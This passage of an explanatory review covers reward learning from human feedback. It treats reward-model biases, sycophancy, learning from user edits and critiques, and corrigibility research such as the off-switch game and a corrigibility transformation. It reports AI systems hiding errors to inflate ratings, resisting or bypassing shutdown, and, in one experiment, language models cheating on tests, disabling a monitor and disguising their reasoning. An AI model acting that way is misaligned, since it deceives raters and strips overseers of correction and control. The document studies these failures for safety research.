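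Confident wording also raised the scores. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it came without such a hedge.

A third test measured sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false. The researchers took only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, then added a suggested answer to the user's question. The table shows how often the suggested answer received the highest score.

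| Reward model | When the user's suggestion was wrong | When it was correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Optimisation can make such a bias much stronger. Suppose that answer A in the earlier example agrees with a user's false belief and answer B corrects it. Optimising for the raters' 60 per cent preference for agreement then raises the model's rate of agreement from 20 to 94 per cent.

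Shapira and colleagues proved that, under weak optimisation, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Because the reward depends on how strongly raters prefer an answer, agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower average. For example, if 55 per cent of raters preferred agreement in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 per cent did in the tenth, the average reward would be higher for correction. Under strong optimisation, however, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can increase sycophancy even if the average favours correction.

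To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. As the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger samples, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

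### Fixing one bias at a time

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from reward models without retraining them. They averaged a model's internal activity over long answers, subtracted its average over short ones, and treated the difference as the direction that represents length. They removed the part of the activity along this direction before the model calculated its score.

This worked for length. When the reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of chosen answers that were correct rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. The same technique reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty. It failed for sycophancy, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with correct ones. Agreeing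 with a user who is right is part of a good answer, so the reward model's internal activity does not cleanly separate agreement from quality.

A rubric makes it easier to see what a reward has learned. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward that adds up weighted scores for named behaviours. The researchers fitted the weights to the preferences of an AI model that followed a written set of principles. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the paper reports that sycophancy still received a positive weight. Because the rubric listed sycophancy separately, the researchers could change its weight, and penalising it reduced sensitivity to users' stated opinions. They also fitted a version in which no undesirable behaviour could receive a positive weight, but both remedies work only for behaviours that someone has listed.

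Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from its reward for every hundred tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. The strongest penalty had these effects.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
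| Average confidence the model stated, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the damage. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt make answers longer and reward models already score them low. The experiment used one model, with four training runs for each strength of penalty.

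Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a fix has removed a bias, shifted it to another feature or overcorrected it. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set, because the trained model will write different answers. They reviewed 30 published works on such fixes, including their own, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift. They recommend training a model on the corrected reward and then measuring several biases in its answers, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

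### Raters who see only part of the result

Even unbiased raters can judge only what they see. Suppose someone asks an assistant to install a program and then rates its final message. A failed installation with a cheerful message may get a higher rating than a successful one with a confusing message.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem mathematically. It assumes that raters estimate the total reward of an attempt from what they can observe and choose between attempts on that basis. Training then maximises the average estimate, J_obs, instead of the true average reward, J. The two are related by

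J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which raters overestimate the reward and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. The table gives invented values for three ways of installing the program.

| What the assistant does | True reward J | Overestimate E⁺ | Underestimate E⁻ | Raters' estimate J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs it correctly and says little | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
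| Installs it correctly but spends a long time documenting each step | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Leaves it broken and hides the error messages | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 |

Training on these ratings favours hiding the errors. If the model couldn't hide them, training would favour the long documentation, although the user would be better off with the quick installation. The paper calls the first failure deceptive inflation, in which the model gains approval by making raters overestimate its performance more. It calls the second overjustification, in which the model gives up true reward to make raters underestimate its performance less.

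The main theorem concerns a policy that is best by the raters' estimates but not actually best. Compared with a truly best policy that the raters' estimates rank lower, it must show at least one of the two failures. Its J is lower and its J_obs is higher, which the equation allows only if its E⁺ is larger or its E⁻ is smaller. The model need not intend to deceive, since training reinforces whatever raters score highly.

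The theorem applies to policies that are optimal for the ratings, so it does not show how far ordinary training goes in this direction. Two experiments described earlier gave related results, although neither involved human raters. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot spilled the food when its reward model could not observe it, and the language model with the length penalty became more confident as its answers got worse. One remedy is to help raters notice what they would otherwise miss. Van Roy mentions debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue over which of two results is better before a person decides.

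### What an edit reveals

Suppose the coffee robot's owner also has an assistant that drafts emails. It writes a long, formal invitation to a friend, and the owner makes it shorter and more casual before sending it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a learner can use this edit. It can imitate the edited text, treat the edited text as preferable to the draft, or count the changes to measure how much work the draft caused. Unlike hired raters, users make edits for their own purposes, so the data cost nothing extra and the users have a reason to get the text right.

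An edit resembles a push on a robot's arm, since both start from what the system produced and change it into something the person prefers. The mathematics is also similar. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one training step on an edit with the Bradley–Terry formula gives

θ_new = θ_old + α(1 − P)[Φ(edited text) − Φ(draft)]

where P is the probability that the current reward already gives to the user's choice. This is the all-at-once update for robot arms, except that the steps become smaller as the reward gets better at predicting edits.

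Suppose the edit makes the email shorter by 0.6 and more casual by 0.2, on features scaled from 0 to 1. With both weights at zero, P is 0.5, so with α = 1 the new weights are (0.3, 0.1). The coffee robot learned the same weights from its first push, and they may contain the same mistake here. If the owner deleted a formal paragraph only to save space, the email became more casual by accident, just as the cup tilted when the owner pushed the arm down.

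Edits can also leave out some of the changes a person wants. Misra and colleagues tested how this affects learning, using language models as simulated users with hidden style preferences. Thorough editors applied all of their preferences to each text, while partial editors applied only some. The training data contained 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails. The table shows the average amount of editing a thorough editor needed to do on new texts, relative to their length.

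| Training method | Summaries, thorough editors in training | Summaries, partial editors in training | Emails, thorough editors in training | Emails, partial editors in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring edited texts to drafts (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
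| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitating partial editors hardly improved the summaries, because the edited texts were still far from what the users wanted. DPO assumes only that an edit is an improvement, so it worked better with partial editors. But when the editors were thorough, DPO made summaries worse than no training did. DPO also tended to produce models that repeat themselves, so the researchers cut off the repeated text before evaluating the summaries.

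No method was best in every column. The last method used the amount of editing after each new text to choose which of the three trained models to use next. It was never the best, but it avoided the worst results. Misra and colleagues did not test training directly on the amount of editing, because their version of that method was too hard to implement.

Real users may add a bias that these simulations lack. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may believe the misconception in the prompt. Users who edit replies to their own questions both write the prompt and judge the answer.

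### Inferring a lasting preference

The edited invitation alone doesn't show whether the user wants all emails to be casual or just those to friends. CIPHER, a method from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), infers such preferences and describes them in words, without retraining the language model. After each edit, it prompts a language model to describe a preference that would explain the changes, such as "informal, short, no closing". It stores the description with a numerical summary of the context. For a new task, it finds the most similar past contexts, combines their descriptions into one and adds it to the instructions for the next draft.

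If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER treats the lack of correction as approval, as some of the robot methods do, and stores the preference it has just used. It does not ask the language model for an explanation in this case, because the model would infer from the lack of edits that the user has no preferences.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER for 200 rounds each on summarising documents and writing emails. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the drafts and played the user. The user's hidden preferences depended on the document's source, which CIPHER was not given. For instance, the user wanted bullet points for encyclopedia pages and a question-and-answer style for film reviews. The table shows the total number of tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced with the best version of each method.

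| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general preference, inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits added to the instructions | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference added to the instructions | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 32 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails. Inferring a single general preference produced worse summaries than learning nothing, because a style that suits film reviews can be wrong for encyclopedia pages.

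CIPHER was less successful at identifying the preferences. The researchers checked whether each description was closer to its source's true preference than to those of the other sources. In the versions in the table, it was for 48 per cent of summaries and 36 per cent of emails, compared with 20 and 25 per cent for guessing. A description can therefore save a lot of editing without being right. Users can at least read and correct it, which they can't do with the weights of a neural network.

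A small study with people gave similar results. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's version to the one based on similar past edits. Three others edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers gave them. They left 60 per cent of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77 per cent of those written using that preference. Because the researchers supplied the preferences, the study does not show whether CIPHER can learn people's own preferences.

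### Learning from written criticism

The owner could also reply to the draft invitation with "too formal for a friend". This comment gives the reason for the correction, which the learner would have to guess from an edit, but it doesn't show what the invitation should look like. According to *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), Scheurer and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on critiques written by people can make models better at following instructions.

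*Critique-GRPO* tested whether criticism helps where scores alone have failed. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, has a model attempt each question several times and compares each score with the average. If one of four attempts is right and scores 1, the average is 0.25, so training makes that attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all four fail, every score equals the average, so the scores don't change the model.

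In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), models trained on scores revised their answers to questions they had got wrong in all four attempts, after receiving one of three kinds of criticism. The shortest only marked the answer as right or wrong, another also gave the correct final answer, and the third was a step-by-step assessment written by a language model. Each kind led to some correct revisions, whereas asking the models to reflect without criticism led to none. A correct revision provides a successful example for training, which the original attempts lacked. However, the critiques were generated by programs for questions with known answers, so they were more reliable than most users' comments.

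Written criticism can also improve the reward model. Some reward models write an assessment of two answers before choosing between them, but their training usually checks only the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that developers then expect the model to learn good reasons merely from choosing correctly. With only two answers, a model can often choose correctly for the wrong reason, for example by picking an invitation because it is shorter when the owner preferred it for its tone. People's written criticism lets a program check the model's reasons as well as its choice.

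It is hard to measure how much users' comments help. Liu and others (2025) had a large language model either revise its answers using users' feedback or write them again from scratch, and a reward model scored the answers from scratch higher. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found the same pattern with a large model but traced it to a problem with the evaluation. Feedback significantly increased the share of revisions that improved the content rather than the style. If an automatic judge misses such improvements, developers may discard useful corrections.

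*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that train a model on a prompt, a critique of its first answer and the revised answer. These methods keep everything the critic wrote, but the model may learn to follow every critique, including wrong ones. If the owner insists that the 14th is a Tuesday when it is a Wednesday, a model that had learned this would put the wrong day in the invitation.

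## Whether a system that learns from corrections will keep accepting them

Pressing the stop button is the most drastic correction an owner can make. The coffee robot stops because it has no way to avoid it, but a more capable machine might block the button or hide whatever would make someone press it. Almost any goal would give it a reason to do so because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people change its goal or switch it off. A machine that learns its goal from people seems to have a reason to be corrigible, because an order to stop is further evidence about what they want. How strong that reason is depends on what the machine already believes.

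### A goal that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes reward learning as a game between a person and a robot. At each step, both see the situation, choose an action and receive the same reward, which depends on weights θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. The paper calls this game CIRL, and many later papers call it an assistance game. The robot's goal in an assistance game is always to get people what they want. A robot that simply adopted the rewards it inferred might instead watch people drink coffee in the morning and try to get coffee for itself.

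Sharing a reward also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. But the robot would then probably make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 but show the robot that they have little preference between the two. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

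### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study shutdown. The robot has one possible action and doesn't know how much that action is worth to the person. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

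Suppose the action is worth +2 or −1 with equal chance. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the robot instead waits for a person who knows the value and never errs, that person will allow the good action and stop the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth

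0.5 × 2(1 − ε) + 0.5 × (−1)ε = 1 − 1.5ε

which is more than 0.5 only if ε is below one third. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, the person allows the good action with probability 0.88 and the bad one with probability 0.27. Waiting is then worth about 0.75. It stops being worthwhile when β falls below about 0.42.

The robot's own confidence matters just as much. If the robot gives the good value probability p, it should wait only when ε is below (1 − p)/(1 + p).

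| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate above which the robot should not wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting for the person's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also proved that a robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if there is any chance that the person will err.

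When the robot's belief about the value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × P(overruled)

Here S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and P(overruled) is the chance that the person goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decision depends on the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if the switch went off at random. S is close to zero for a toddler alone in a self-driving car, and the car already knows that it should drive safely to nursery, so it should not offer the toddler an off switch.

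Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that if people sometimes give mistaken orders, a robot that correctly infers their preferences from those orders serves them better than one that always obeys. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. This behaviour is desirable if the robot's model of the person is right.

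### What else the game assumes

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version its code was written for. Each of the four combinations is equally likely, and running the code has these values.

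| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. They earn 1.75 if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which can crash the computer. So even when the person is perfectly rational and the AI shares their goals, the AI sometimes does best by acting without asking. An AI that can tell the person everything it has observed can safely leave every decision to them. But Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information makes the AI defer less.

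The game also lasts for only one round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends it to 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes one, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot rightly concludes that this action is bad, but stays on because the other might be good and there are 99 rounds left to find out. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this, because someone who wanted to hear the other proposal would have said "wait". Asking also takes people's time, so the best robot will sometimes act without asking.

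### When the machine's model is wrong

All these results assume that the robot's model of the possible rewards is right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes the model wrong. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates the value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

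The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as it should be under the theory. But it prefers the risky action whichever value θ has, so nothing the person does to reveal θ can change its decision. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which results in a loss of 50. This lowers the average over all cases by 2.5, and the other cases can't make up for it because none of their outcomes is worth more than 2. Adding a shutdown command just before the damage doesn't help, because the faulty robot assigns a higher value to carrying on than to shutting down.

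A switch that overrides the robot's calculations does help. The person orders the safe action and uses the switch if the robot takes the risky one, which earns 0.9 on average. But if there is a way round the point where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it. Carey tried two further repairs:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the robot obey, but robots without the fault then shut themselves down too, and nobody gets any benefit from them.
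- A payment equal to what the robot would have earned by carrying on leaves it nearly indifferent. A trivial cost of avoiding the switch is then enough to make it accept shutdown, and a trivial benefit is enough to make it avoid the switch.

These games are designed to produce failures, so they don't show how often real systems would fail. They matter because people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, and in an assistance game the switch works only if the prior and the reward model are free of serious errors. Carey would prefer a small, separately verified shutdown module and a machine with no incentive to remove it.

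### A machine that has finished learning

Even without a programming error, a machine's uncertainty shrinks as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that in their game, the off switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide what to do. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to the whole approach.

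In its example, a machine considers three possible goals. While pursuing the first, it sees people approach the shutdown button and concludes that the right goal is either the second or the third, with equal probability. No outcome is good under both of those goals. The values below are invented.

| What the machine does | Value if the second goal is right | Value if the third goal is right |
|---|---|---|
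| Pursues a compromise between the two | 4 | 4 |
| Shuts down and leaves the task to people, who know the goal | 6 | 6 |
| Avoids shutdown, finds out which goal is right, then pursues it | 9 | 9 |

The machine would shut down if it had only the first two options, but with the third it resists, and it can work this out long before it has learned anything more. If it were made to believe that people's behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, it would lose the third option, but also its reason for deferring to them.

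If one of the two goals is right, the machine's resistance gets people 9 instead of 6, which is hard to call a failure by their own standards. Resistance is dangerous when the right goal is not on the machine's list, because the machine then becomes confident in a wrong goal and treats people's attempts to stop it as errors. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as part of a dispute between Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It describes an imaginary AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is.

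### Does wider uncertainty solve the problem?

Defenders of assistance games reply that the problem is the list of goals the machine considers. If the machine assigns some probability to every goal people might have, including the true one, it will take an order to stop seriously for as long as it has reason to.

The simulations by Milli and colleagues partly support this. A robot that lacked some of the features people cared about obeyed less than it should have, while a robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more. The robot with extra features still served people better than blind obedience would have, but the one with missing features could serve them worse. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to give robots too many features rather than too few.

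A calculation shows how much depends on the probabilities the robot gives its hypotheses. Suppose the coffee robot proposes a short cut across its owner's desk, worth 2 if the owner is happy with it and −1 if not. The owner has allowed it three times, always with the desk clear, and makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time. Today there is a laptop on the desk. The robot considers three hypotheses: the short cut is always fine, it is never fine, or it is fine only on a clear desk. The third is true. The robot gives it some probability and divides the rest equally between the other two.

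| Initial probability of "only on a clear desk" | Belief that the short cut is fine today | Value of acting at once | Value of asking | Orders to stop before the robot obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.94 | 1.86 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1 |

In the middle row, the true goal is on the robot's list, but the robot still crosses the desk without asking. If the owner tells it to stop, it treats the first order as a mistake and carries on. It asks beforehand and obeys at once only in the last row. So the true goal has to start with a substantial probability, and a designer who doesn't know which exception will matter has to spread the probability over a great many of them.

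Some systems can work with large lists of possible goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites AssistanceZero, which gave useful help in the video game *Minecraft* while considering more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. But those goals all belonged to one game, and exact reasoning over everything people might want is out of reach. Designers also can't simply make the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less helpful.

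Uncertainty about goals also can't make up for a wrong model of people's errors. If the robot in the last row believed that its owner erred 20 per cent of the time, it would act without asking.

The reply therefore works best in new situations, where earlier evidence leaves real doubt, and for machines whose designers foresaw roughly the right alternatives. It is weakest against the errors the off switch is meant for, which are those nobody foresaw.

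### Building acceptance into the goal

Another approach makes accepting corrections part of the goal, so that it doesn't depend on the system being unsure what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this with several separate rewards in strict order of priority. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) converts almost any reward function into one under which accepting corrections is always best.

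In Hudson's example, an agent on a grid has the goal of reaching a target. On the way, it has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. Without added rules or rewards, the agent walks straight to the target and ignores any request. If its designers forbid it from ignoring requests, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes back to the tile to trigger a request.

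The transformation has three parts:

1. Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts any update to the agent's goal and one that refuses it at no cost. Shutting down counts as an update.
2. For each action, the agent predicts how much of the original reward it would earn in total if it refused updates and kept its original goal.
3. The agent receives this prediction as its reward for choosing the action, whichever version it picks, plus a small bonus δ if it picks the version that accepts updates.

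The new reward is

R(s, a) = Q(s, a while refusing) + δ if the agent accepts

where Q is the prediction for action a in situation s. The agent gets this reward as soon as it chooses and cares about nothing later. Here is how it works on the grid, with invented values and δ = 1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refusing shutdown | 10 | 10 |
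| Go straight to the target, accepting shutdown | 1 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refusing shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accepting shutdown | 8 | 9 |

An agent that had to accept every request would compare the second and fourth rows of the middle column and press the button. The transformed agent gains nothing by pressing the button, because its predictions already assume that it can refuse without penalty. It also loses nothing by being switched off, because it has already received its reward. It still plans ahead, because Q includes rewards from later steps.

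### What Hudson proved and tested

Hudson proved that the new goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates that arrive through a designated channel. Until somebody requests an update, the agent pursues the original goal as well as it would have without the transformation, and no other corrigible goal would make it do better. The agent also lets people interrupt an action halfway through, and has no reason to tamper with its own reward, because the reward arrives before the action has any effect. An extended version covers agents that the agent might create, provided the designers can list the actions that would create incorrigible ones.

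The proofs require that the original goal assign no value to the agent's keeping that goal, and that an action have the same effects whichever goal the agent has.

In a grid-world experiment with 64 training runs, crossing the tile triggered a shutdown request 90 per cent of the time. The transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of tests in one layout and 92 per cent in another, while each of the four alternatives accepted it in less than 10 per cent. Agents that could not refuse shutdown requests pressed the button to disable them in 62 and 80 per cent of tests, much as Carey's faulty robot got around its switch.

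In another experiment, agents picked fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit triggered an update to a new goal. The transformed agents accepted an update in 95 to 98 per cent of tests, depending on the amount of fruit, while ordinary agents did so in about 5 per cent. Agents that could not refuse updates largely avoided the supervised fruit, so they received one in only 30 to 65 per cent of tests. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but less well when it was scarce.

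Hudson also tried the idea on three language models. They had to write code that passed tests, which they could do only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the instructions mentioned a command that disabled the monitor, the models used it in 73 per cent of cases. In the transformed version, the instructions told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it, and the rate fell to 1 per cent. The share of cases in which they tried to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost zero.

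This last result is weaker evidence than it looks. The models were directly instructed not to disable the monitor and were not trained on the transformed reward, so the experiment mostly shows that they obeyed. They also continued to cheat in 92 per cent of cases, which is expected because Hudson's method changes only whether a machine accepts correction.

The guarantees apply only to an agent that maximises the transformed reward. Training may produce an agent with some other goal, as it did in CoinRun, although Hudson argues that training on this reward would still favour accepting updates, because an agent always earns more by taking an action and accepting updates than by taking the same action and rejecting them. The predictions also have to be accurate. An agent has no reason to avoid an action that happens to block updates if blocking them doesn't lower its reward, so designers have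 to make interfering with the channel reduce the reward at least slightly. An agent could also block updates as an unintended side effect, or do serious damage before anyone requests an update.

The transformed agent accepts any update that comes through the designated channel, without checking whether it is an improvement. A robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, might ignore the button if a toddler pressed it or its owner pressed it by mistake. Hudson warns that somebody could use the channel to make a beneficial machine serve private ends, and suggests commitments, regulation or oversight bodies to control who may use it.
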